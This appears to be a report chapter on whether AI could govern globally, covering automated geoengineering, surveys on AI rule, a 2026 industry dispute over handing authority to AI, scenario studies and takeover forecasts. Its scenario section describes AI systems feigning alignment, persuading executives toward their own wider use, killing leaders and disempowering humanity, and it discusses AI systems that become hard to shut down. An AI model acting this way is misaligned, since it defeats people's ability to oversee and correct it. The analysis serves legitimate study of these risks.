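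Researchers have already automated the central task in simulation. In model runs from 2018, led by scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, an algorithm checked the simulated climate once a year and adjusted releases at four latitudes. The adjustments were meant to stabilize the average global temperature and the temperature differences between the northern and southern hemispheres and between the equator and the poles. The algorithm, a simple feedback rule like those used in thermostats, largely succeeded.

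The real climate would be harder to control, because operators could not run it again to separate a trend from a passing fluctuation. The present El Niño may add 0.1–0.2°C to global temperatures, according to *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温* (Pan, 2026). A controller that treated 0.15°C of this warming as a trend would add about 1.5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year and make the world too cool once El Niño had passed. Better AI could help distinguish trends from fluctuations.

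| Task | What software could do | What people would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Combine data from satellites, balloons and ground stations | Who owns the instruments and whose data count |
| Adjusting releases | Move the climate towards a target | The target, and whose rainfall matters most |
| Flying | Schedule and pilot the aircraft | Which countries host the bases |
| Handling complaints | Estimate whether the haze made a drought more likely | How much proof is enough, and who pays |
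| Ending the programme | Plan a gradual reduction | When emissions have fallen far enough |

Choosing the target is difficult because countries want different climates. Russia might accept more warming than India would. Releasing the haze mainly in one hemisphere can also shift tropical rain towards the other, and studies link cooling of the north to drought in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. With releases at four latitudes, a controller can steer a few global measures, but it cannot give 193 countries the rainfall each wants, however intelligent it is. Someone therefore has to decide which countries bear the remaining harm.

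Hughes (2026), in *AI for Climate Stabilization*, goes much further and describes AI as becoming the "core operating system" of planetary climate stabilisation, with forecasts 10,000 times faster than those of conventional models. Fast forecasts would let governments compare thousands of release plans before choosing one, but would not show which plan was fair. A model trained on past weather might also be unreliable under a permanent artificial haze, which nobody has observed.

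If the flights stopped suddenly, the warming that the haze had hidden would return quickly, which researchers call "termination shock". If 70% of it came back within ten years, a programme offsetting 0.3°C would add about 0.2°C of warming in that decade, somewhat less than the present rate. One offsetting 1.3°C would add 0.9°C, more than three times the present rate, on top of any new warming from greenhouse gases. Crops and wildlife would have little time to adjust.

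If one AI system ran the whole fleet and nobody else could, governments would therefore hesitate to shut it down, even if it had started to favour some countries over others. Its owner could demand concessions by threatening to stop the flights. In practice the system would be close to a ruler, even though the treaty might describe it as an administrator. Governments could avoid this by keeping a second control centre, with its own staff and software, that could take over without interrupting the flights.

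A commission of people would have time to meet annually, review the proposed releases and vote on them. The haze lasts long enough that a gap of a few weeks would matter little, and the simulated controller made only one adjustment a year. The case for continuous AI control is therefore weaker here than in cyber-defence. Automation would help most if war or political collapse kept the commission from meeting for years. An automated fleet might continue through such a period as long as somebody supplied fuel and sulphur, but its ability to run without the commission would also make it hard to remove.

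A country could also begin geoengineering without a treaty. Researchers have estimated that an early programme would cost a few billion dollars a year, which one large country could afford. Unlike emissions cuts, which fail when too few countries take part, a single country's programme could change the climate for the whole world. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, governments could not agree even on a resolution about the technology. A country that started alone would choose the target itself, and its AI system would change the weather in other countries to meet that target.

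### AI's energy use and a divided world

AI also adds to emissions. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that electricity for data centres of all kinds caused about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and its highest scenario for 2035 was about 500 million. Carbon Brief reports total greenhouse gas emissions of 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, so these figures amount to 0.3% and 0.9% of that total. Companies have expanded their building plans since, so the highest scenario may prove too low. Even so, AI's direct effect on global temperature is small next to that of cars or coal.

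An AI system that enforced emissions limits would have to enforce them on the power stations that supply its own data centres. If an AI company ran the system, a government that lost a ruling would have good reason to suspect a conflict of interest. *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health* (Creutzig, Denton, Hine and six co-authors, 2026) includes planetary harm among the risks of AI and argues for governing the technology as a global commons. That would put more rules on AI without giving it a role in making them.

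Climate damage may also leave governments less willing to cooperate. In July 2023, with El Niño under way and food prices rising at home, India banned exports of most white rice, and importing countries had to find other suppliers. Global Governance Futures' *The Future of Conflict in an Age of Climate Extremes* includes a scenario in which climate extremes change the nature of conflict between states and increase investment in geoengineering. If that happened, countries would have more reason to seek control of geoengineering themselves rather than trust a shared system.

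Lövbrand, Oels and Steig (2026) already place climate politics amid a rupture in the rules-based international order. An AI system could administer emissions worldwide only if countries accepted common limits, and a decade of worse floods and harvests could lead them to spend on sea walls and grain reserves instead.

Climate pressure is more likely to increase AI's authority over disaster aid than over emissions limits. Donors have already agreed to let forecasts trigger payments before floods, as in Bangladesh, and more frequent disasters would strain the officials who now assess each case by hand. A government can join such a scheme without accepting a limit on its emissions, and it has an immediate reason to want payments on time.

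## Whether people and governments would consent

Few people in recent surveys want AI to make political decisions for them, although a sizeable minority think it would decide better than their representatives. Governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons but have made few firm promises to keep them in charge of anything else.

Legitimacy can mean the right to rule, which philosophers debate, or the belief that a ruler has that right, which surveys measure. Treaties require the consent of governments, and what governments accept may differ from what their people want. The V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, estimated that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024.

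### How wording changes the answer

In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain asked people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI system with access to the public's data. According to Proto Thema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021), 51% of European respondents and about 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour, while 60% of American respondents and 69% of British respondents were opposed. The Chinese figure is weak evidence about willingness to give up a vote, because China does not choose its national parliament in competitive elections.

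Two years earlier, IE University's *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) found that only one in four Europeans would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. The surveys covered different countries, but wording probably explains part of the gap, because the 2021 question included a cut in the number of politicians, which many people would support even without AI.

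People may still prefer a human in charge even when told to assume that the AI is better. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* asked 3,010 adults in ten European countries to choose between a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes and a flawless AI boss. About 90% chose the human. People may want different things from a boss and a government, but the result suggests that many care about who makes decisions as well as how good those decisions are.

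Young Americans seem more open to the idea. In a late 2025 poll of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, 41% supported giving an advanced AI system control of most public policy decisions and 49% were opposed, according to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*. The pollsters also asked about letting AI control all of the world's largest militaries, which is closer to global governance than most survey questions. 35% supported this, but the question said the purpose was to reduce deaths in war. Support would probably have been lower if the question had also described what could go wrong. The Heartland Institute, which sponsored the poll, presented the results as a warning.

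The size of the AI's share also matters. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a study in which more than 60% of people approved of a system that gave AI 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians 75%. A quarter of the votes can be very powerful, even though it sounds like a minor share. An AI system with 25 votes in a parliament of 100 would get its way whenever at least 26 of the 75 politicians agreed with it.

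Voters have been less enthusiastic about actual AI candidates. An "AI mayor" candidate in Tama, a city of 150,000 people near Tokyo, lost support after the first attempt and won only 516 votes in 2022. Most such candidates were publicity projects with weak software, so their failure does not show how voters would treat a capable system.

### Support at each level of authority

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs international surveys about AI called Global Dialogues. The ninth round, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, included questions that roughly match the four levels of AI authority.

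| Closest level | What participants considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | An AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% chose this as the best way to handle community decisions |
| Mediator | An AI that looks for common ground | 38.0% would use it whenever it might help, but 13.5% would base new rules on what it found |
| Administrator | An AI that applies existing rules quickly, instead of a longer meeting in person | 33.0% preferred the AI |
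| Ruler | An AI that decides on people's behalf | 3.7% chose this as the best way to handle community decisions |

Only 8.4% of respondents wanted another person to decide for them, so a large part of the resistance is to letting anyone else decide. Even when they assumed that AI decided more accurately than people, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

The sample is not representative of the world. Participants joined through an online research platform, and 67% were under 35. Young people were more favourable to AI in both the 2021 survey and the American poll, so a representative sample might well be more hostile. The questions also concerned community decisions, and people who want a vote on a local park may not expect one on a methane treaty.

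A 2020 German experiment comes closer to international government because it concerned European Union decisions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that Starke and Lünich compared reactions to decisions made by people, by AI and by both together. Participants considered AI illegitimate as the sole decision-maker but were more accepting when it supported politicians.

### Trust in chatbots

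CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* found that 58% of people trust chatbots more than politicians, which partly reflects how little they trust politicians. Trust also doesn't imply consent to be governed. Family doctors rank above chatbots in the same index, yet few people want their doctor to run the country. And while 55% trust chatbots, only about 34% trust AI companies. The lower figure may be more relevant, because someone would have to build and maintain an AI system that governed.

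CIP has published conflicting figures on whether people think AI could make better decisions than their representatives. In the ninth round, 36.6% agreed that it could, and Agnew, CIP's research director, gives 37%. But CIP's *Democracy and AI* reports 58% agreement when the comparison is with local elected representatives. The index also gives 58% as its figure for trust, so the higher figure may be a labelling error. The lower figure is safer to use, and is still about ten times the share who wanted AI to decide for them.

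People are also more willing to use AI in their own lives than to let it make decisions for them. *TechnikRadar 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,009 people by acatech, the German academy of engineering, found that 39% used AI tools without hesitation, but only 15% had no problem with AI making decisions for them. It also found that 48% feared losing control over their own decisions, compared with 62% in a comparable British study.

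Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that more than half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligence. Those voters would presumably also reject being governed by it, but they might still accept a less powerful AI system that checks shipping records.

### The case for handing over authority

The main argument for AI rule is that it could produce better results. The Jakarta Post (2026) compares it to technocracy, in which rulers earn legitimacy through what they achieve rather than how they came to power. On this view, an AI administrator that cut methane leaks and kept gas prices low would have a stronger claim to authority than a committee of diplomats that did neither.

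Supporters also argue that refusing to hand over decisions can cause deaths. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reports their argument that people should drive much less once there is statistical evidence that self-driving cars are safer. They also say that keeping control could become unethical if AI could prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person.

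This argument supports letting AI make most decisions more strongly than it supports removing people's power to overrule the AI. Suppose an AI system that distributed emergency food would save 1,000 more lives a year than human officials do. If officials kept a veto, used it in 5% of cases and were wrong every time, about 50 more people would die each year. But if the veto could also stop a failure that would otherwise kill ten million people, keeping it would save lives on average if the yearly chance of that failure were above one in 200,000.

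The argument for AI rule most specific to global governance is that an AI system could be impartial between states. It has no home country, no career to protect and no relatives whom anyone could threaten. But it has makers, and it may favour some countries over others, as tests have found that existing models do. Even if engineers removed all such bias, the powerful countries whose consent matters most would have the least reason to give it. A small state that usually loses disputes with a powerful neighbour would gain from an impartial judge, but the neighbour would lose its advantage.

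### The case against

*Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) argues that the final decision in a democracy belongs to the people, however much data a government has processed, so algorithms should assist political decision-makers, not replace them. A good decision does not by itself give anyone the right to impose it, just as a neighbour who would manage your money better than you do has no right to take it.

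In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher raises a related objection to rule by algorithm, which he calls "algocracy." He starts from an old argument for rule by experts. If some political decisions are better than others, and some people are better at finding them, those people seem to deserve more power. A standard reply is that reasonable citizens disagree about who the experts are and need not defer to them. Danaher thinks rule by algorithm is even harder to justify, because people may be unable to follow how an algorithm reached its result, let alone take part in reaching it. He doubts that society can either resist such systems or adapt to them without giving up other things it values.

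Much of human government is already opaque. Hardly anyone has read a full trade agreement, but a citizen who objects to one can find a lawyer who has, and an opposition party can campaign against it. If no lawyer can follow an AI system's reasoning, people can judge the system only by its results, which may take decades to appear.

AI systems are also harder to hold accountable. Voters can remove a minister, and a court can jail a corrupt judge, but an AI system has no career or freedom to lose. Governments could hold its owner responsible or shut the system down. Both remedies work against an AI administrator if somebody can prove the fault, but not against an AI ruler.

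The hardest problem may be that people disagree about what a good result is. Suppose the two countries in the methane dispute share an allowance of 100,000 tonnes. One has 30 million people and produces 40% of the gas, while the other has 10 million people and produces 60%. The first country would get 75,000 tonnes if the allowance were divided by population, but 40,000 if it were divided by production. Both rules are impartial in that they ignore which country is which. As with climate debts, an AI cannot determine through intelligence alone which rule the countries ought to accept.

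### The weak democracy of global bodies

All these objections compare AI with self-government, but people do not govern themselves through existing international organisations. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Five countries hold vetoes in the Security Council under a settlement made in 1945. Voters do not elect the judges of the World Court and cannot dismiss the officials who run treaty secretariats. A defender of AI can fairly ask how much democracy people would lose if AI replaced these organisations.

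Erman and Furendal argue that global governance needs at least a minimum of democracy to be legitimate, however good its outcomes. Their distinction between bodies that set aims and bodies that carry them out would still let AI do much of the technical work. But if governments use the weakness of existing bodies to justify an AI ruler, people lose the chance to repair that weakness. Members of the UN could now, in principle, change the voting rules or create an elected assembly.

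This answer is weaker for people whose governments ignore them. Someone in a dictatorship has no say over the ambassador who votes in their name, and might reasonably prefer a fair AI administrator. They would still be relying on other people's promise that it was fair, and their dictator would have to agree to the arrangement.

The public seems to care about both procedure and results. *Legitimacy Politics* (2023), a study of seven international organisations, reports experiments in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Participants received information about how the organisations make decisions and how well they perform, and both kinds of information changed their beliefs about legitimacy. An AI system that clearly improved an organisation's work might therefore win some public support, even if it lost some by reducing members' influence. The experiments did not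 involve AI, so they cannot show which effect would be larger.

### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, AI companies quarrelled publicly over handing authority to AI. On 25 November, Axios published Mills's report that many people inside Anthropic commonly held the view that superintelligent AI should have some decision-making power. Anonymous sources familiar with internal discussions said that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. The report does not establish how many employees hold this view. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Axios that it was extremely common in AI safety circles to expect a handover, though not everyone who expected it thought it was good.

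Axios also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

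Other executives had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Earlier that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that offering people a cure for cancer in return for all control over their future was "a terrible sales pitch".

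Amodei replied to Axios the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will and saying that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought more automation of such tasks could save many lives, but that some uses might need limits, including using AI to build its own successors. He also accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

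Axios stood by its report and said it had covered Anthropic's response at length. The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address the earlier remarks Axios had quoted. Still, the report and the denial can both be true on the main point, because Amodei was describing his own position and some of his employees may hold a different one.

The executives' stated positions are also closer than their quarrel suggests. Altman, at a conference in November, and Amodei, in his post quoted in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), each called a handover of government or of society's future "a terrible idea". All of the executives run companies that sell increasingly autonomous AI and have commercial reasons to reassure the public.

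Amodei's distinction is clear for a car but less so for a treaty, where completing a task can mean governing. Calculating a methane penalty and deciding next year's cap are both tasks, but the penalty takes money from a country that may object. Governments that wanted to apply his principle would need to say which results people could overturn, and how.

### Governments' promises to keep people in charge

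The best-known promise concerns nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use them. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. In December 2024, Congress made it US policy that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons must require positive human action.

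The Lima statement still appears to stand, since neither government has publicly renounced it. But it is not a treaty, and Biden left office two months after the statement. Neither side can check the other's systems. The statement also covers only the decision to launch. If a president received an AI system's warning that missiles would land in eight minutes, the president would still decide whether to launch, but on evidence that nobody had time to check.

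Commitments about other weapons are weaker. In December 2024, 166 countries, including the United States, voted for a General Assembly resolution to continue talks on autonomous weapons. A year later the United States voted against a similar resolution. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on such weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but not necessarily a person's approval of each strike.

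The US government also resisted a company's attempt to impose a stricter limit. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, the government excluded Anthropic in February 2026 after the company refused to let it use Anthropic's AI for domestic surveillance or for weapons beyond human control. The dispute shows that the government did not want a supplier to guarantee human control of weapons. It does not prove that the Pentagon plans to remove that control, because the dispute was partly about who sets the limits.

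Promises about human oversight of AI in civilian government tend to describe present practice. According to a Bundestag document, the German government says it currently focuses on AI that supports officials, with a "human in the loop". It says that whether AI could one day carry out a whole administrative decision would depend on technical feasibility, the law, the effect on basic rights and sufficient human oversight. A government could decide within a few years that some services meet these conditions for automation.

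### Authority without a request for consent

AI could gain authority even if most people would reject it in a referendum. A dominant AI project would not need to hold one. In gradual disempowerment, there is no single decision that people could vote on. A climate emergency could give a government an excuse not to hold a vote.

People may watch a government's use of AI less closely when it works well. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,198 people on the use of AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Reading about AI's efficiency increased participants' trust in government but reduced their sense of control. Both fell when participants read about the risks, such as becoming dependent on the system or being unable to challenge it. A government that publicises only the gains could therefore win support for a system that people would reject if they also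 knew the risks. Almost half of the participants already wanted less AI in government, and 19% wanted more.

People may also let AI argue for them before anyone asks them to let it make decisions. In CIP's ninth round, 30.6% were comfortable with AI generating their arguments, 26.6% with AI representing those arguments, and 9.5% with AI attending a meeting in their place. Each choice saves time and seems harmless. But if an official then uses AI to summarise the submissions, people could take part in a consultation without writing or reading much of it. CIP warns that "democratic surrender" could become the default.

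Even a formal vote might not establish consent. AI systems have already proved more persuasive than expert human debaters, so if one campaigned for its own authority, or helped governments campaign for it, a majority in favour would be weaker evidence of what people wanted. Voters would need a real chance to hear the opposing case and a later vote that could reverse the result.

International organisations can also act without explicit agreement by using a "silence procedure". The chair circulates a proposal, and it passes unless a member objects before the deadline. The UN General Assembly used this method in 2020, when the pandemic prevented meetings, and gave members at least 72 hours to object. In the methane treaty, parliaments might have approved a system of human inspectors, and years later the secretariat could circulate a technical annex that let software issue the findings. A small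 country's delegation might never open the annex if it had only two diplomats and forty other documents to read that week.

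## What scenario planners and forecasters have said

Scenario planners have described futures in which AI systems govern the world, but they rarely say how likely those futures are. Forecasters give numbers, but mostly for related events such as the arrival of AGI, a weaker UN or a loss of human control over AI.

### Who wrote the scenarios

*The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five stories about how AI might develop, each with two endings. The stories are meant to help policymakers test their plans. *Three worlds in 2035*, by Engelke, Lindsay and Saffo at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes an international order that muddles through, one that China leads, and one that climate change has destabilised.

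The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) includes five scenarios for the governance of AGI up to 2035. They follow interviews with 55 leading figures in AI and the Delphi study in which a human-run body with narrow AI assistants came first by a small margin. The scenarios range "from failure to success", according to the Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. The authors are Ben Goertzel, Mariana Todorova, David Wood, Jose Cordeiro and Jerome Glenn. The Millennium Project lists a post in the organisation for all of them except Goertzel, who once proposed the AI nanny, so the scenarios mostly reflect the thinking of one network.

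The Millennium Project's scenarios, released in August 2026, concern how people govern AGI, and people could still make all the rules in a successful one. But the organization said when it released them that AI systems more capable than people could "manage much of the infrastructure of civilization". Those systems would then be administrators on a very large scale, and they would become rulers if people could no longer take that work back.

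Wood had already published a failure scenario on his blog (Wood 2024, in *Dateline*). He calls it "self-unfulfilling" because he hopes readers will act to prevent it.

| Scenarios | Who made them, and how | End date | Highest AI authority | Main drivers | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations' five AI futures | A think-tank team, which combined nine yes-or-no conditions and consulted 20 experts | 2028–2032 | Ruler, in one or two of the ten endings | AI ability, rivalry | None |
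| Atlantic Council's three worlds | Three of its fellows, who considered how present trends might interact | 2035 | None in global bodies | Rivalry, changing institutions, climate | None |
| Wood's failure scenario | One futurist, after discussions with others | 2036 | None over governments, though AI is tied into weapons | Rivalry, weak institutions, climate | None |

### How AI comes to run the world

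The nine conditions behind the first set include whether AI makes AI research at least three times faster, whether a known method keeps AI aligned once people can no longer judge its work, and whether the United States and China are both spending heavily to win an AI race. Another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, China and the EU, have signed a binding limit on AI development.

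The Centre for Future Generations started with nine yes-or-no conditions, which allow 512 combinations. It discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised the stories with experts' help. None of the nine conditions concerns AI holding public authority. The Centre arrived at the stories in which AI ends up governing by working out the consequences of fast AI progress.

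In the story "Take-off", AI companies automate their own research because they expect their rivals to do so. By 2028 the chief executive of the leading American company is asking its AI system, Pantheon, for strategic advice. When the US president asks the company to release the system to the public, the executive refuses at first, but Pantheon persuades him to agree. By 2030 AI systems run entire organisations. People still hold the top positions, but their job is to approve what the AI recommends, because those who overruled it in the past usually turned out to be wrong.

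The AI system gains this authority through gradual reliance over only about four years, rather than through a treaty or a company's conquest. In the story, the system also argues for its own wider use, which most accounts of gradual reliance leave out.

In the first ending, "The cognitive revolution", the AI systems continue to serve people fairly well. They suppress misinformation and promote policies that prevent unrest, and by 2032 their coordination between countries is producing "a de facto global government". People are healthier and richer, and the systems consult them regularly. But some of the systems have developed a drive to solve hard mathematical problems and occasionally spend resources on this that people would have used differently.

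It is unclear whether these systems are rulers or very powerful administrators. Most people in the story feel that they have lost control. Yet at the end humanity slows technological progress to decide what future it wants, which would be impossible if nobody could overrule the systems. The story does not describe what would happen if people chose something the systems opposed.

In the second ending, "Loss of control", the systems have only been pretending to be aligned. In early 2032 small drones kill dozens of political and business leaders within a day, and the people who replace them all want to build robots faster. The AI systems have different goals, so they negotiate a compromise and build a single successor, Descendent, to pursue it. Descendent leaves people protected zones that together are about the size of North America, and by 2196 only 220 million people remain.

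Both endings share the same history up to 2030, so a government in the story could not tell from the AI systems' good behaviour which ending it was heading for.

Descendent closely resembles Consensus-1, the AI that rival systems jointly design in AI 2027. The resemblance is weak evidence that such a merger is likely, because the two sets of writers knew each other's work. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Tom Davidson of Forethought were among the 20 experts. The think tank's staff also exchanged ideas with the AI 2027 team.

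### Where people stay in charge

In the other eight endings, AI changes which people have power. In "Silicon blackmail", five American companies control AI so completely that a threat to leave Europe could cripple its economy. In "Licensed utopia", a treaty allows only licensed companies to build the most advanced AI, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects them. The companies pay a 25% tax, which member countries share. A supermajority of those countries must approve any increase in the permitted level of AI ability. Older AI models help to check newer ones, but governments make the decisions.

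Of these stories, "Multipolar world" is the most relevant to the idea that deadlocked rivals will turn to an AI arbiter. China surrounds Taiwan with warships, a nuclear standoff follows, and both powers agree to pause some military AI. Neither trusts the other, so they need a neutral party, and human auditors from other countries fill that role instead of an AI. The two powers let the auditors into their data centres and reluctantly give them more authority after each new crisis. The EU then argues that it needs advanced AI of its own to understand what it is monitoring, which raises the question of who will monitor the EU.

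Outside the "Take-off" endings, AI gains the most practical authority in "Hot war", where command systems on both sides launch retaliatory strikes within seconds, with little human oversight. These systems would determine whether a war spread, which matters more than most treaties do, but they would not govern after it ended.

Events since April 2025, when the writers stopped adding new developments, have made some of the scenarios less plausible. In "Plateau", AI agents keep failing at long tasks and progress has largely stalled by late 2026. But in METR's tests, AI systems have kept completing longer and longer tasks, which is strong evidence against "Plateau". The test results are weaker evidence for "Take-off", because in that scenario AI systems must also acquire good judgement about research, and the models that Epoch AI tested still fell short on judgement.

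### The same pressures without AI rule

The Atlantic Council's three scenarios start from world politics instead of AI. In one of them, "The reluctant international order", the UN neither collapses nor recovers. A doomsday cult uses AI to design a deadlier form of smallpox in 2029, and intelligence services stop it at the last minute. The scare leads most governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, to support a new agency, run by people, that oversees the use of AI in biology. Technology companies and scientific organisations join the agency as formal members.

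In "China ascendant", the United States turns inward. Taiwan accepts a settlement with Beijing in 2030 after years of pressure, without any fighting. China keeps the UN but changes it from within, for example by placing more of its candidates in technical bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union. The scenario leaves out the organisations that China has already founded outside the UN.

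"Climate of fear" has the most climate pressure. Roughly 150 million people have had to move, border walls are everywhere, and both governments and private groups are experimenting with solar geoengineering. Many people doubt that geoengineering can work without global rules, but nobody proposes that an AI system make those rules, and AI appears mainly as a heavy user of electricity.

Rivalry, weaker institutions and climate pressure are all present in these worlds, but AI governs in none of them. Such pressures may not lead to AI rule, or the worlds may have lacked an AI capable of ruling, because Engelke and colleagues gave AI a small part. It is impossible to tell from the scenarios which explanation is right. The Centre for Future Generations varied AI ability in detail, but its nine conditions did not include the strength of the UN or the state of the climate. The "Four visions" study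 combined AI, climate and governance, but AI rules in neither of the two stories described earlier.

Wood's scenario includes very capable AI as well as all three pressures, and it ends in extinction. Humanity ignores a series of warnings, some of them real. One is the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people and were caused by software that pushed the plane's nose down against the pilots' efforts. Later warnings are invented. In one, set in 2028, a group opposed to technology gets an AI system to design a virus that kills nearly a billion people.

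In one scenario, campaigners win pledges that AI will never have complete control of dangerous weapons and that independent auditors will check new systems. Many politicians sign without meaning it, and the richest secret projects never join. Then the climate tips into a new state and harvests fail. People demand AI-designed geoengineering, which helps some regions but brings drought and floods to others. Leaders of the harmed regions ask for the geoengineering to stop, but the countries responsible refuse. Someone releases a virus aimed at those countries' leaders, hostile software spreads in response, and nuclear weapons launch because buggy AI systems are connected to them in ways nobody had understood.

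Wood's ending depends on a long chain of failures, and that exact chain is very unlikely. But one part of it usefully corrects the idea that a climate emergency would push countries towards a shared AI system. In his story, an emergency makes people want AI's help immediately, before anyone has agreed whose climate it should protect. Countries then fight over the AI's plan instead of submitting to it.

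### Why planners leave out the odds

The Centre for Future Generations decided against giving each story a likelihood because it wanted policymakers to think through every possibility. Engelke and colleagues say their worlds are "not forecasts or predictions". The British government takes the same approach in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which it wants departments to use as a shared starting point for planning.

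A scenario can be useful for testing a plan even if nobody knows how likely it is. For example, a foreign ministry that wants to know whether it could still negotiate after losing access to American AI only needs to think that the loss is possible and would be harmful.

Planners choose scenarios to be different from one another and useful to discuss, so an unlikely future can take up as much space as a likely one. Having AI run the world in two of ten endings therefore does not imply a 20% chance of it happening. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, says it left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did not consider these futures unlikely, but thought that futures with misuse would be more relevant to policy.

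A set of scenarios without probabilities is also hard to prove wrong. The planners can claim success if the world of 2035 resembles one of their three worlds, but they never predicted that it would. The AI Futures Project took a greater risk of being proved wrong with AI 2027, because it aimed for accuracy and attached dates.

### What foreign-policy experts expect by 2036

The Atlantic Council publishes a yearly survey of what people expect. For *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), 447 people from 72 countries responded in November and December 2025. About half were American, roughly three-quarters were men, and a similar proportion were over 50. They came from the Atlantic Council's own network, according to its *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), so they are not a random sample of experts.

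| Expected by 2036 | Share who expect it | Share who expect the opposite | What would still have to happen for AI to run global governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI exists | 58% | Not reported | Governments would have to give it authority, or it would have to take it |
| The UN has less influence | 71% | 6% | AI, rather than states or companies, would have to fill the gap |
| The World Trade Organization has less influence | 65% | 11% | Its members would have to prefer an AI system to human arbitrators or to no ruling at all |
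| The United States or China dominates the world alone | 11% | About 90% expect the two to compete | The dominant power would have to govern through AI, or lose control to it |

The survey defined AGI as a system "matching or exceeding the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task", a demanding standard that concerns only ability. None of the survey's ten main findings is about AI holding public authority.

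The last row bears on dominance by one AI project. If 58% expect AGI and about 90% expect no single dominant power, at least about 48% must expect both. These respondents do not seem to think AGI will quickly give its owner control of the world. They may have reasons for that view, or they may have answered the two questions without connecting them.

The percentages are shares of people, not probabilities, so the same 58% result could come from groups with very different average estimates. If the 58% who expect AGI each think it has a 60% chance and everyone else thinks it has a 20% chance, the average is 43%. If the two figures are 95% and 40%, the average is 72%.

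Answers can also change faster than the world does. The share of respondents who expected nobody to use a nuclear weapon in the following ten years rose from 52% to 78% in one year. The share who thought climate change would produce the largest increase in international cooperation fell from 49% to 19% in two years. A ten-year outlook should not usually change that much so quickly, so respondents were probably reacting to recent news, though changes in who took part may have contributed. The share who expected the world to be worse in ten years was steadier, at 60%, 62% and 63% in three successive surveys. The first two of these figures come from *Welcome to 2034*, by Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, and the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035*.

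Expertise in one subject may not carry over to another. Of the respondents, 58% expected China to be the leading economic power by 2036. Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, who study the world economy at the Atlantic Council, replied that the experts were "very likely wrong", because at 2025 growth rates China's economy would not overtake America's until 2041. People who study alliances and wars may know no more about AGI than they do about growth rates, so their views on the UN deserve more weight than their views on AGI.

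Even those views predate the American withdrawals of January 2026 and China's founding of its AI organisation. Both events would probably have strengthened the respondents' expectation of a weaker UN, but they give little indication of whether AI will take over the UN's work.

### Forecasts of losing control

Forecasts of AI takeover come closer to the subject, because an AI that had taken over would rule. Three are especially well known. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk from power-seeking AI by breaking that risk into steps.

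| Event | Who gave the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5% |
| The same outcome, caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | A different group of researchers in the same survey | Median 10% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Median 0.38% |
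| The same event | AI experts in the same tournament | Median 3% |
| Misaligned AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | About 5%, with a later overall estimate above 10% |

These events differ from AI-run global governance. The researchers' question combines extinction with disempowerment, so an answer of 5% could mean 4% for extinction and 1% for life under an AI ruler, or the reverse. The tournament question counts only extinction, so it excludes a peaceful AI world government. None of the questions covers an AI administrator that governments could still dismiss, which is the kind of authority they seem most likely to grant.

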